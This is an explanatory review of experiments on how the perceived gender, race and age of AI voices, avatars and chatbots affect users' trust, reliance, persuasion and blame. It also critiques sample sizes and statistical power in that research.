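# How the perceived gender, race and age of an AI affect trust, obedience, persuasion and blame

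## What a demographic cue is and how its effects are measured

AI systems that talk to people usually present a character. A voice assistant has a voice and a name, a video avatar has a face, and a companion chatbot may have a life story. These features often suggest a gender, age or race. Since the 1990s, researchers in psychology, communication and human-computer interaction have run experiments to test whether these suggestions affect how much people believe a system, do what it asks and blame it when something goes wrong.

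Suppose a bank offers spoken investment advice in two synthetic voices that read the same words, one at a pitch of about 110 hertz (cycles per second) and the other at about 210 hertz. Most customers will hear the first voice as a man's and the second as a woman's. If customers who hear the lower voice invest more, an experimenter can attribute the difference to the voice, because nothing else has changed. When designers offer two agents that share a personality and differ only in voice, users can choose between them only by gender, as *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) points out.

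A persona is the character that an AI system presents to users through its name, voice, face, manner and stated background. A demographic cue is any feature of a persona that suggests a gender, race or age. The perceived gender, race or age is the one that users attribute to the AI, whether or not the designer intended it. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022), a review of 35 papers on humanoid robots, describes encoding, in which designers add gender cues, and decoding, in which users attribute a gender. Users tend to attribute a gender even when designers leave out gender cues, and *Alexa, Google, Siri* cites research in which people assigned a binary gender even to ambiguous voices.

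### The channels that carry a cue

Pitch is the best-studied channel. Cinar and Kıbrıs (2023), in *Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences*, give typical ranges of 165 to 255 hertz for women and 85 to 180 hertz for men. Between 165 and 180 hertz the ranges overlap, and listeners need other features, such as resonance or breathiness, to identify gender. Pitch also affects other judgments. Cinar and Kıbrıs recorded human speakers posing as election candidates and made a higher and a lower version of each recording, roughly 40 hertz apart. Voters more often chose the lower version of the same person and rated it more competent and trustworthy. An experimenter who lowers a synthetic voice to make it sound male may therefore also make it sound more competent through an effect of pitch that occurs within each gender, and it is hard to separate this effect from that of perceived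 gender.

Speech also carries accent, intonation and inflection, which listeners automatically process as signals of identity, according to *Disclosure By Design* (2026). An accent can suggest nationality, ethnicity or class. A voice can also suggest age. Goodman notes in *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust* that a disproportionate share of consumer voice assistants sound like younger women.

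A name can suggest gender, race and age at once. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) took names for simulated users of language models from North Carolina's voter rolls. It kept a first name only if at least 90% of the people with that name belonged to one combination of gender and ethnicity, and used the average age of everyone with the name as the age it suggests. The same procedure would work for naming an AI. Pronouns are a subtler cue, and one robot experiment in Perugia and Lisy's review used only pronouns. Others in the review used facial features, hairstyle, clothing, colour or body proportions.

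Photorealistic avatars add skin tone as a cue. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) built a simulated job interview with four AI interviewers. Skin tone and facial structure suggested whether each interviewer was black or white, and jawline and hairstyle suggested whether it was a man or a woman. All four wore professional clothes and spoke with the same voice settings.

The remaining channels are verbal. A stated biography, such as "I worked as a nurse for thirty years", suggests an age and, to many readers, a gender. A stated training population is a claim about the people whose data shaped the system, for example that it learned from the judgments of older women. Unlike the biography, this claim could be true of a machine.

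Channels also affect one another. Apple intends its Siri voice Quinn to be gender-neutral. *New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025) describes an experiment in which listeners tended to rate Quinn as female-sounding, and more so when the screen showed a woman's portrait, even though the portrait was unrelated to the task.

### From a cue to an action

Before an adviser's voice can change what a bank customer does, the customer must notice the cue and place the adviser in a category, such as "woman". The category must then bring to mind a stereotype, or a sense that the adviser is or is not like the customer. This must affect a judgment, such as whether the adviser understands shares, which in turn affects whether the customer buys. *Beyond the Machine* (Curșeu and Radu, 2026) proposes much the same chain for AI in general: people use voice, name and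 face to place the system in a social category, then judge its warmth and competence, and those judgments influence whether they accept or resist it.

A demographic cue can change one response to a machine without changing the others. Perugia and Lisy found that a robot's gender had its strongest effect on stereotyping and did not affect how much people liked or accepted the robot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) likewise treats perceiving a machine as a social being and trusting it as separate responses, since the first can occur without the second. An experiment showing that people describe a robot in stereotyped ways therefore does not show that the cue affects trust, still less behaviour.

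### The founding experiment and its rivals

This research began with the "computers as social actors" (CASA) thesis, which holds that people apply social rules and stereotypes to machines that show social cues. Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed it in the early 1990s, after experiments in which people were polite to computers and preferred to work with computers presented as teammates. They argued that human brains evolved in a world where anything that talked was a person, so people respond this way automatically, even when they know they are dealing with a machine.

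Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested this for gender with 40 participants. A computer with a recorded male or female voice tutored them on two topics, "computers and technology" and "love and relationships". A second computer, with a different recorded voice, then praised the tutor's performance. The voices were the only gender cue. Participants found the praise more convincing in a male voice. They also rated the female-voiced tutor as more informative about relationships and less informative about technology than the male-voiced one. Afterwards, all of them said the male-voiced and female-voiced computers were no different.

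The experiment is elegant, but forty people is very few. Xu and colleagues later pooled 44 estimates of how social cues of all kinds affect trust in robots and found a small overall effect. An experiment with 40 people will usually miss an effect that small, and will tend to exaggerate it when it does detect it. The 1997 experiment also used recordings of real people, so participants may have been judging the speaker on the tape. Jones and Zellou (2024), in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, repeated the idea with 85 American students, an app-style tutor and commercial synthetic voices. The gender of the voice affected neither what students remembered nor how they rated the tutor, on either topic. This sample was also small, and 61 of the 85 were women, so the study does not refute the 1997 result, but it does mean that result should not be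 cited as settled.

Role congruity theory makes a more specific claim, and began as an account of prejudice among humans. *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders* (Eagly and Karau, 2002) argued that people see a mismatch between their expectations of women and of leaders, so they regard women as less suitable for leadership and judge the same leadership behaviour less favourably in a woman. *Testing and Extending Role Congruity Theory of Prejudice* (Koenig, 2007) states the general claim that prejudice arises when members of a group enter a role that does not fit the group's stereotype. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a persona will be less credible when its perceived group is a poor fit for its role, task or topic.

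Similarity attraction is the tendency to like and trust those who seem to resemble oneself. Scimex's *We're more likely to trust an AI voice that sounds like us* reports online experiments in which participants rated an AI voice as more trustworthy and likeable when it resembled their own, but not when it was built to sound average. Social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel introduced, holds that people sort themselves and others into groups and favour their own. Tajfel's experiments produced this favouritism even with arbitrary groups. If a user resembles an AI in accent or manner but does not think of it as a member of the same group, only similarity attraction would lead the user to trust it more.

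Finally, users may discount the cue. A synthetic voice is no evidence of how well a system analyses shares, and most people know that. Some evidence supports the broader idea that people hold back socially with machines. In an experiment by Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), participants worked harder to manage the impression they made when they were led to believe that their interviewer was a human rather than a computer. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared artificial agents with human partners who performed equally well. People saw the agents as less competent and likeable and attributed less responsibility to them, yet trusted them about as much. These differences count against a strict reading of CASA, which predicts that people respond to machines and humans in the same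 way throughout. But comparing machines with humans does not show whether users ignore a machine's apparent gender.

If the investment adviser has a female voice and customers think of investing as a male field, CASA alone predicts only that they will treat the adviser as they would treat a woman in that job. Role congruity complements CASA by predicting that the adviser will lose credibility on investing, and that the loss should disappear or reverse when the same voice advises on childcare. Similarity attraction predicts that women will trust the voice more than men do, whatever the task. Social identity theory makes the same prediction, provided that customers are thinking of themselves as women or men at that moment. If customers discount the cue, the male and female voices will do equally well.

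Evidence that people apply human gender stereotypes to AI assistants is mixed. Videira and DeAndrea (2026), in *Gender and task alignment influences the credibility of feminine but not masculine AI assistants*, found the pattern that role congruity predicts only for feminine assistants. Those perceived as very feminine were most credible on stereotypically feminine tasks and least credible on masculine ones, while the task made no difference to masculine assistants. In *Do Men Have No Need for "Feminist" Artificial Intelligence?*, however, both men and women rated a finance coach with a female voice most favourably. Participants in *Trust in gendered voice assistants* found a male voice more secure and a female voice more competent. This fits no familiar human stereotype, and the study suggests that people are developing separate gender expectations for machines.

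### Reading an experiment

Most of these studies use a between-subjects design, in which each participant meets only one version of the persona and the researchers compare groups. Participants therefore cannot guess the study's purpose by noticing that the voice has changed. But the groups also differ by chance, so this design needs more people than a within-subjects design, in which everyone meets every version. Lau and colleagues ran a typical "two-by-two" study, in which the interviewer either did or did not match the participant's race, and either did or did not match their gender. Each of the four groups had 51 to 57 people, and everyone received the same scripted rejection, so differences between the groups could not come from some people getting better news than others.

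A main effect is the average effect of a cue over all conditions. An interaction means that the cue's effect depends on something else, such as the task, the user or another cue. Suppose that customers rate a male-voiced adviser 7 out of 10 on investing and 5 on childcare, and a female-voiced adviser 5 on investing and 7 on childcare. Both average 6, so gender has no main effect. A report of "no overall difference" would be accurate but would leave out the two-point gap on each task. Interactions are also harder to detect. In a two-by-two experiment with equal groups, the difference between two differences has twice the standard error of a main effect, so detecting one of the same size takes about four times as many people. Small studies that report only an interaction therefore deserve some suspicion.

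A manipulation check asks participants what they perceived. Lau and colleagues asked them at the end to name the avatar's gender and race. Without a check, a null result could mean either that the cue had no effect or that participants didn't notice it. At least a dozen of the 35 papers in Perugia and Lisy's review report no check. Some checks had surprising results. In one experiment, participants rated a robot with no gender cues as more male than the one the researchers had designed as male.

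### What the experiments measure

"Trust" in a headline can refer to quite different results. The table separates the outcomes, using the bank's adviser as the example.

| Outcome | Meaning | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Willingness to depend on the system | Agreement with statements such as "this adviser is dependable" |
| Reliance | Acting on the system's output | How often customers follow correct advice, and how often they follow wrong advice |
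| Deference | Giving the AI's judgment precedence over one's own | How far customers move from their first answer towards the AI's |
| Compliance | Doing what the AI asks | The share of customers who send a document on request |
| Obedience | Compliance with an order from an agent in authority | How many orders from an AI supervisor employees carry out before they refuse |
| Persuasion | A change in belief, attitude or choice caused by a message | Opinions on a fund before and after the adviser's pitch |
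| Blame | Holding someone responsible for a bad outcome | How customers divide responsibility for a loss between the AI, the bank and themselves |

Deference can be measured by the weight of advice, which is the final answer minus the first answer, divided by the advice minus the first answer. A customer who plans to put 10% of her savings into shares, hears a recommendation of 30% and settles on 25% scores 15/20, or 0.75. A score of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. Whether a high score is good depends on the advice, because people can rely on a system more or less than its accuracy warrants. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* describes both risks for self-driving cars, where too little trust leaves a useful system unused and too much leads to misuse.

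Trust questionnaires vary widely. *Gendered anthropomorphism in human–robot interaction* used two statements, that the robot assistant is "dependable" and that it is "trustworthy", on a nine-point scale. Lau and colleagues used 27 items, 18 on cognitive trust and 9 on affective trust. Both rely on self-reports, which can be affected by politeness and the wish to appear unprejudiced. Behaviour depends on other things, including how sure people are of their own answer, how much is at stake and how much effort it takes to check.

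A cue can change how people rate an AI without clearly changing how they perform with it, so a questionnaire alone can mislead. In Jones and Zellou's experiment, students rated a tutor with a Spanish accent as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful than one with an American accent, but their recall of its facts did not differ significantly. Recall was slightly better with the American accent, a difference that chance could explain, though a larger study might find a small effect.

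*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found a similar split when it varied two non-demographic cues, how warm an AI sounded and whether it framed its explanations to suit the user. Neither cue changed rated trust, and there was no evidence that trust explained the cues' effects on persuasion or reliance. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted its competence less but relied on it more. Belief in the AI's competence was correlated with reliance, but participants rated their trust after making their decisions, and people who have just followed advice have a reason to call the adviser competent.

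## The gender and race people assign to AI that shows neither

Even when a company gives its AI no face, voice or human name and users see only text, they tend to assign it a gender and race themselves. Curșeu and Radu trace this to early childhood, when people begin to sort one another by gender, race and age. In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) found across nine studies that people think of AI systems in social terms, including systems with little or no persona, such as a smart vacuum cleaner and a chess program. Stereotypes about competence differ by race and gender, so a system that seems competent may also make people think of someone of a particular race or gender.

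### Asking people for an AI's race

The most direct evidence on race comes from *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence*, by the American psychologists Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026). They ran eight supplementary studies and five main ones, and preregistered the main ones (recorded their plans in advance). Dolan (2026) describes the work for the news site PsyPost in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*.

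Study 1a had 459 US adults, with equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic or Latino participants. From a standard list, they picked the racial or ethnic group they associated with each of these technologies: computers, robots, chatbots, self-driving cars, machine learning algorithms and "AI" in general. On average they chose White for 72% of the technologies. The researchers tested this figure against a strict benchmark of 50%, since random picking from six categories would give about 17%. Participants tended to choose White whatever their own race. If they had all named their own group, White would have come to about 25%.

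Because a list of races invites people to pick one, Study 1b replaced the list with an empty text box. Independent coders classified the answers of another 465 US adults, again balanced by race. Participants named a race for 75% of the technologies, and 71% of those answers were White, or about 53% of all answers. The question still asked about race, so Dolan's description of the racial answers as spontaneous is generous. In a supplementary study that offered a "no race" button, people who chose a race anyway were still more likely to pick White. These results show which race comes to mind when people are asked about race, but not whether they think about race when they ask a chatbot for something like a recipe.

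It is also unclear whether participants thought the technologies themselves had a race. They named a group that they associated with a technology, and people can associate a group with something that has no race. For example, Dolan mentions earlier experiments in which Americans associated vegetarianism with White people. Similarly, someone may call a self-driving car White because they picture White buyers.

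Gamez-Djokic and Waytz allow for this in their explanation, which gives two reasons for the pattern. The first is that Western cultures treat White as the unstated default and link it with status, intelligence and technical skill, so people extend a stereotype about intelligent people to intelligent machines. The second is that people infer an AI's race from who programs it, who uses it and whose knowledge went into its training data.

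Participants in Japan and India also tended to associate faceless AI with Whiteness. This helps rule out the explanation that American participants simply guessed the largest racial group in their country, since the same approach would have produced a different answer in Japan and India. The inference about programmers and users better explains the results in those two countries, because American companies make many of the best-known chatbots.

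### Trust in recommendations and the choice of work

Across the studies, people who saw AI as White also tended to trust its recommendations more. Dolan reports this as a link, which could have different causes. For example, perceived Whiteness might raise trust, or people who already think highly of AI might picture it as White because they hold the stereotype that White people are more competent. Russell Sage Foundation's *The Whiteness of AI and Its Implications for Employment Outcomes* describes a $75,000 grant to the same two psychologists for survey experiments on perceived Whiteness, trust, objectivity and the fairness of AI decisions. These experiments may provide better evidence.

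The result on training data comes from an experiment in which participants assigned work to systems that were identical except for a statement about whose data had trained them. They gave less intellectually demanding work to a system when the statement named Black and Latino adults than when it named White adults or no group. Nothing else varied, so the statement caused the difference. Participants can't have been objecting merely to data from a narrow group, because data from White adults alone would raise the same objection.

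It is less clear whether they saw the system itself as Black or Latino. They may instead have thought less of the data, which would be prejudice against the people who supplied it. Like the system trained on White data, the system with no stated group received more demanding work than the one trained on Black and Latino data. This would happen if people assume that an unlabelled AI is White, but also if they gave the unlabelled system no race and marked down only the one with the Black and Latino label. *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (Dancy, 2025) used a similar statement about training data in a cooperation game between people and AI agents.

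### Cave and Dihal's argument

Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, had already argued, mostly from cultural evidence, that the English-speaking West imagines intelligent machines as White. Popular research robots such as Nao and Pepper have white casings, and the much-televised robot Sophia has a White face. White actors play the Terminator, the androids of *Blade Runner* and Ava in *Ex Machina*, and voice two film AIs that have no body, HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Samantha in *Her*. Even plain text can suggest a race through dialect. Cave and Dihal cite Mark Marino's view that ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, produced standard White middle-class English.

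They also searched Google Images for "artificial intelligence" in April 2020, using an anonymous browser so that their search histories would not affect the results. Many of the top pictures were too abstract to suggest any race. Two showed White human hands, and two showed humanoid robots that were white in colour.

Four pictures are weak evidence, and the inference from white plastic to a White person is easy to challenge. A critic in Quillette's *the white of the ai* (2021) complained that the paper calls AI White because images of AI contain a lot of white. That criticism doesn't apply to the evidence from film casting, but it partly applies to the image search. Cave and Dihal cite an experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, who recoloured pictures of the Nao robot to match human skin tones. Between 53% and 70% of participants gave the robot the race that matched its colour, and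 only 7% to 20% chose "does not apply". This shows that people will assign a race to a robot when its colour imitates skin, but not that they read ordinary white plastic in the same way. The studies by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz are more useful on this point, because their list included a chatbot and an algorithm, which have no casing.

The simplest of Cave and Dihal's three explanations is that White designers and writers make machines in their own image without noticing. Cave and Dihal think this is true but incomplete, because the same industries have often given aliens a different race. For example, Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian stereotype. The survey answers cannot test this explanation because they come from people who use and hear about AI, not from those who design it.

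Another explanation is that Western culture has long attributed intelligence, professional work and power to White people, so a machine with those attributes seems White too. The training-data experiment fits this explanation well, though it tested the reverse inference, from a racial label to how demanding a job people thought suitable. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* describes a study in which more than 1,000 Americans assigned colours to robots according to their jobs, and their choices showed familiar biases. According to the magazine, researchers disagree about whether such biases persist outside the laboratory.

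The most speculative explanation is that White robot servants let White people imagine a life of ease from which people of colour are absent, even as servants. If this is right, people should imagine machines as White in menial jobs as well as prestigious ones. If they instead choose a robot's colour by the status of its job, the explanation based on intelligence and power fits better. A survey of which race people associate with AI provides little evidence about the wishes behind that association.

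Cave and Dihal also expected most White viewers not to notice any race in a human-like machine, while people of other races would notice its Whiteness. In Studies 1a and 1b, participants of every background showed the same preference for White, but this is weak evidence against the prediction because the question made all of them think about race. The Japanese and Indian results go beyond the original argument, which Cave and Dihal confined to the English-speaking West. Western films and products might have spread the association between AI and Whiteness, but people in Japan or India could also have reached it by thinking about who builds AI.

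Cave and Dihal speculated that people might favour a machine's suggestions over a person's even more when they see the machine as White and the person is not. The correlation with trust makes this worth investigating, but it cannot confirm a claim about people choosing between a machine and a human.

### Male by default, depending on the task

People appear to see AI as male by default. Widder (2022), in *Gender and Robots*, reviewed 46 studies of social robots from 2018 or earlier and concluded that people see robots as male even when designers include no gender cues. In one study, researchers asked older adults to draw a robot, and most gave it male or neutral features. In another, people named a robot that did not look human, and only 1% of the names were female. Neutral answers were common in both studies, so the studies are better evidence that people seldom see robots as female than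 that they usually see them as male.

Siino and Hinds, whose study is in Widder's review, spent about 100 hours observing and interviewing staff at a northern California hospital that was trying to introduce a delivery robot. The robot did not look human and could use either a male or a female voice. Female department heads and lower-status workers, who had the robot imposed on them, spoke of it as a man, in some cases before they had seen it. The male engineers and senior administrators in charge of it mostly called it a "vehicle" or a "computer".

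Some of the laboratory evidence is weaker than it looks. Jung and colleagues showed 144 undergraduates a robot with pink earmuffs, a man's hat or neither. The students saw the robot with earmuffs as female and the other two versions as male, and the researchers concluded that robots are male by default. Widder objects that the experiment shows only that this robot looked male. Widder's review was not systematic and stops before chatbots based on large language models became common.

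In *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, Wong and Kim (2023) tested whether the male default extends to a system with no body. In five preregistered studies with 1,552 participants, people more often saw ChatGPT as male, whether or not they had first seen a demonstration of its main abilities, such as summarising text. When the demonstration showed ChatGPT giving a user emotional support, the perception could reverse, even though the product and its name were the same.

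The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may be another exception to the male default. Widder cites a study in which people were more likely to give Roombas to women than to men, and suggests that people are less likely to see the machine as male because they associate it with housework. However, owners gave Roombas female names about as often as male ones, which doesn't show a female default. The gifts are also poor evidence of the machine's perceived gender, since they may only reflect beliefs about who does the cleaning.

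A robot's task does not always change the gender people assume it has. In another study from the review, a robot instructed people on either a typically male or a typically female task. People made more errors on the female task and were less willing to accept the robot's help in future, even when the robot had female cues. Widder takes this to mean that people still regarded the robot as naturally male, but they may instead have thought that robots of any gender were unsuited to the work.

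### A cue that came from grammar

In some languages, an AI can hardly talk about itself without suggesting a gender. In Urdu, for example, a chatbot that writes "I will do it" has to use either a masculine or a feminine form of the verb, whereas the English sentence doesn't indicate gender.

*Designing Around Stigma* (Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot, based on a large language model, that answered questions about menstrual health. Thirteen college women in Lahore, Pakistan, used it for two weeks. The designers gave the chatbot no instructions about gender, but when it wrote in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu in the Latin alphabet, it referred to itself with feminine verbs such as *karungi*, "I will do". The grammar required a masculine or feminine form, and the model used the feminine, perhaps partly because of the subject of the conversation.

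One user had hesitated to ask personal questions because she did not know whether the chatbot was male or female. She then inferred its gender from a feminine verb: "I found out that it was a female. Then I started questioning." Her reaction is understandable in Pakistan, where about 95% of women prefer a female gynaecologist, according to a figure cited by Shahnawaz and colleagues. They connect the preference with religious norms of modesty and pressure from families. A masculine verb might have kept her from asking about her health at all.

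Most of the others did not describe the chatbot as a woman. Five called it a machine, a robot or AI, and another remarked that no human could type so fast. Three of the 13 wrote only in English, where verbs do not show gender. No group used a version with masculine verbs, so the study cannot show how often the feminine form made a difference. The account of its effect is based mainly on what one woman said in an interview afterwards.

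One of the women who thought of the chatbot as a genderless machine still wanted to know who would read her messages, and said she would change what she asked if the reader were a man.

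## Whether a male or a female persona persuades more

*Persuasive Robotics* (Siegel, Breazeal and Norton, 2009) tested whether a humanoid robot's gender affected how people responded to it. For six weeks at the Museum of Science in Boston, the robot talked to visitors for about five minutes each and then asked for a donation. Its body was androgynous, and the researchers changed only its recorded voice, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Persuasive Robotics* project page. Men were more likely to donate when the voice was female, while women showed little preference.

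Siegel (2009), in a master's thesis also called *Persuasive Robotics*, gives the figures. Each visitor had five one-dollar bills from the researchers. The robot appealed for donations to help distribute technology, and visitors could put as much of the money as they liked in a box and keep the rest. These were the average gifts:

| | Female-voiced robot | Male-voiced robot |
|---|---|---|
| Men | $2.78 | $1.96 |
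| Women | $2.47 | $2.61 |

Most gifts were close to either nothing or the full five dollars, so the amounts varied widely within each group. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around their average, was about $2.30. The 82-cent gap among men is about a third of that, and Siegel found no statistically significant difference in the amounts.

The evidence is stronger on how often people gave anything at all. Men gave more often to the female-voiced robot, with a p-value of about 0.027. If the voice made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about 27 of every 1,000 such comparisons. Among women, the p-value was about 0.61. These separate results don't show that men and women responded differently. That requires testing the interaction between the robot's gender and the visitor's, which had a p-value of 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

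Whether visitors were alone also seemed to matter. Women gave more often to the male-voiced robot when alone and to the female-voiced one when with other people. Men strongly favoured the female voice when alone, but hardly at all when with others. This three-way interaction had a p-value of 0.011, but the analysis divides the visitors into eight groups of at most a few dozen people each, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

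The questionnaire showed a cross-gender pattern more clearly. Men rated the female-voiced robot as more credible, trustworthy and engaging, while women rated the male-voiced robot higher. Men accounted for nearly all of the difference in trust and engagement.

A weakness in the design could affect all of these results. Visitors filling in the questionnaire could hear the robot talking to the next person, so the researchers avoided switching voices often. They used one voice for a large group of visitors, then changed it after a long pause or on another day. If one voice happened to be used with a more generous crowd, the crowd's generosity would look like an effect of the voice.

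The test of robot gender also had fewer participants than the project's total of more than 300 passers-by, because the project included tests of a handshake, of standing distance and of telling visitors that a person controlled the robot. The test of human control had 82 participants. Siegel's thesis describes the impact of robot gender and the other factors as "huge", which the donations do not seem to support.

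### Small studies that disagreed

Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, did not find the cross-gender pattern in trust. Their 72 participants, 41 men and 31 women, played a game of mixing a drink for an alien. At each of ten steps, they could pick an ingredient themselves for one credit or pay two credits to let a robot adviser choose. The robot had a projected face and a synthetic voice, and gave its advice in forceful phrases such as "Definitely, choose honey!" A correct choice earned four credits, but players learned which choices were correct only at the end. Half the players had an adviser of their own gender, and the other half had one of the opposite gender.

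Average trust was about 4.8 on a seven-point scale in both halves. Players asked the female adviser for help 5.0 times on average and the male adviser 4.6 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. Asking for help is closer to reliance than to persuasion, but it does show how players behaved, and it hardly correlated with the trust they reported.

Ghazali and colleagues concluded that a robot of the opposite gender provokes more psychological reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to restrict their freedom to choose. Only one of their two measures supports this. Players wrote down an average of 0.69 negative thoughts about a robot adviser of the opposite gender, compared with 0.31 about one of their own gender, but they reported slightly less anger at the adviser of the opposite gender. The two measures combined showed no significant difference.

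The adviser's expression had a much larger effect. Players gave an adviser with upturned eyebrows and lips an average trust rating of 5.3, compared with 4.4 for one with downturned features. They also asked the upturned one for help about once more per game. The experiment could therefore detect large effects, and the adviser's gender did not have one.

*The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness* (2024) reports that when a voice assistant recommended for or against a product, participants found middle-aged male voices and younger female voices the most persuasive and were more likely to follow their advice. Participants described the middle-aged male voices as confident, knowledgeable and experienced, and some called the female voices friendlier and more soothing.

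Peng, Mattila and Sharma, hospitality researchers at Pennsylvania State University, found that male robots were more persuasive, but only to some women. Neuroscience News' *Robot Gender and Design Influence Customer Choices* describes their two experiments, published in 2025. In the first, 239 online participants rated their own sense of power, meaning their ability to influence other people and their surroundings. They then imagined that a service robot in a new restaurant recommended a breakfast burrito. The robot differed only in colour, which was grey to suggest a man or pink to suggest a woman. Women who felt low in power found the grey robot more persuasive. There was no such difference among men who felt low in power or among people of either gender who felt powerful.

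Peng's explanation is that people who feel powerful rely on their own judgment and pay less attention to social expectations. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the robot's gender made so little difference to men who felt powerless. The finding is another three-way interaction, and splitting the participants by robot colour, participant gender and high or low power would put about 30 people in each of the eight groups. Colour is also a crude gender cue. A pink robot may look like a toy, so people may take its menu advice less seriously.

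The second experiment tested whether "cute" features would remove the difference. The participants were 156 American students, whom the researchers treated as a low-power group because students depend on academic staff for their results. The students interacted with a real restaurant robot carrying a tablet that showed a male or female face with big eyes and a round outline. They then judged the robot's recommendation of avocado toast in a scenario on a computer. Men and women responded similarly to both faces, and the researchers concluded that cute features can reduce the influence of a robot's gender.

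However, Neuroscience News describes every robot in this experiment as cute. Without ordinary male and female faces for comparison, the experiment cannot show that cuteness removed the effect of gender. The students might have ignored the robot's gender anyway, either because they did not feel powerless or because people respond differently to a face than to pink paint. The researchers suggested that hotels could use male robots to sell room upgrades, which goes well beyond what these experiments support.

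### Political calls to 4,300 people

Many political studies find that women persuade less than men on average, although the evidence is mixed. Ethan Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Purdue University used AI to test whether women's voices are the reason. Dolan (2026) describes their experiment, published in PNAS in 2026, in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*. When two people talk, the effect of a speaker's voice is hard to separate from the effect of their speaking habits. Women sometimes use more tentative language, for example, and even trained actors struggle to keep such habits constant in a live conversation. A language model can follow the same instructions whichever synthetic voice speaks its words.

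The researchers recruited about 4,300 US adults through the survey company Verasight in May and June 2025. Participants first gave their views on government spending on national defence and on aid to the poor, two issues that divide Americans fairly evenly. For each issue, they said whether the spending does more harm or good, whether it should rise or fall, and whether it strengthens democracy. The researchers combined the three answers into one attitude score.

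The researchers grouped participants by gender and party, then randomly assigned people within each group to a version of the call, so each version had a similar mix of men, women, Democrats, Republicans and independents. Half of the participants were assigned to discuss defence, which people commonly associate with men, and half to discuss aid to the poor, which people commonly associate with women.

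An AI caller with a male or female voice then phoned each participant. The callers used 14 synthetic voices with various accents, according to a Russian news report, Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026). Software recognised the participant's speech, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote a reply, and a synthetic voice spoke it. Over two or three minutes, the caller asked about the participant's position and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. Participants knew in advance that the caller would be an AI, but it did not say so during the call. Afterwards, the researchers measured the participants' attitudes again.

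Male and female voices did not differ significantly in how far they moved people's views. On average, the calls shifted attitudes towards the position the AI argued for, so ineffective arguments can't explain the lack of a significant difference.

The size of the shift did vary with the topic and the participant's gender. Participants moved further on defence than on aid to the poor, and women moved further than men. The researchers assigned the topic at random, so it is reasonable to conclude that it caused the first difference. They could not assign gender, and according to Век, they warn that the second difference does not show that being a woman makes someone easier to persuade.

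The different tasks may explain why Busby's result differs from Cinar and Kıbrıs's finding that voters preferred the lower-pitched version of the same speaker. Those voters were choosing between candidates, which encourages people to compare voices. Busby's participants each heard one caller make a case, and the content of the case may have mattered more than the voice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, traced AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to the amount of information it supplies.

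The experiment's implications for human speakers are less clear. The researchers used AI callers partly to learn why women have less political influence, and Dolan writes that the cause may lie more in the issues and the listeners than in how women sound. This inference depends on the CASA thesis, because it assumes that people respond to a synthetic female voice much as they would to a woman. Participants knew that the caller was an AI. If they discounted its gender for that reason, the two voices would have done equally well even if listeners are biased against real women. The experiment supports a firmer conclusion about AI that people know is AI, as customers usually do when they phone a company's assistant.

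### How the old and new results can both be honest

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a comparison between two groups of equal size, the smallest true difference that an experiment can detect with 80% power is approximately

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

where d is the difference in standard deviations and n is the number of people in each group. The term √(2/n) is the standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone would create between the groups. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the 5% level. The extra 0.84 ensures that a true effect of size d will pass that threshold four times out of five.

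Ghazali and colleagues compared two groups of 36 people, so the smallest difference they could reliably detect was 0.66 standard deviations (standard error about 0.236). Busby and colleagues had about 2,150 people per voice and could reliably detect a difference of 0.085 standard deviations (standard error about 0.0305). The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect one-eighth the size takes about 60 times as many people.

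If male voices were more persuasive by 0.085 standard deviations, an experiment with 2,150 people per group would detect the difference in four out of five attempts. An experiment with 36 per group would get a significant result only about 6.5% of the time, little more than the 5% expected if there were no effect. To be significant, its estimate would have to be at least 0.46 standard deviations, more than five times the true difference. About one in six of these significant results would favour the female voice.

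Researchers could therefore run a small study carefully, report it accurately and still publish a very misleading number. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to show large effects, some of them in opposite directions. The disagreement among the robot studies is roughly what we would expect if the average effect of gender is weak or zero, though it doesn't prove that.

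The Boston donations are an example of this problem. If the gap of about 0.35 standard deviations in the amounts men gave was the true effect, a researcher would need about 128 men per voice, or 256 in total, to detect it reliably. The whole project had just over 300 participants, men and women combined, spread over several tests.

Small studies that find no effect need the same caution. Ghazali and colleagues found almost identical average trust in advisers of the same and the opposite gender, but with 36 people in each group, the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about half a point on their seven-point scale. Their result rules out an effect as large as that of the adviser's expression, which was about 0.95 standard deviations, but not a modest one.

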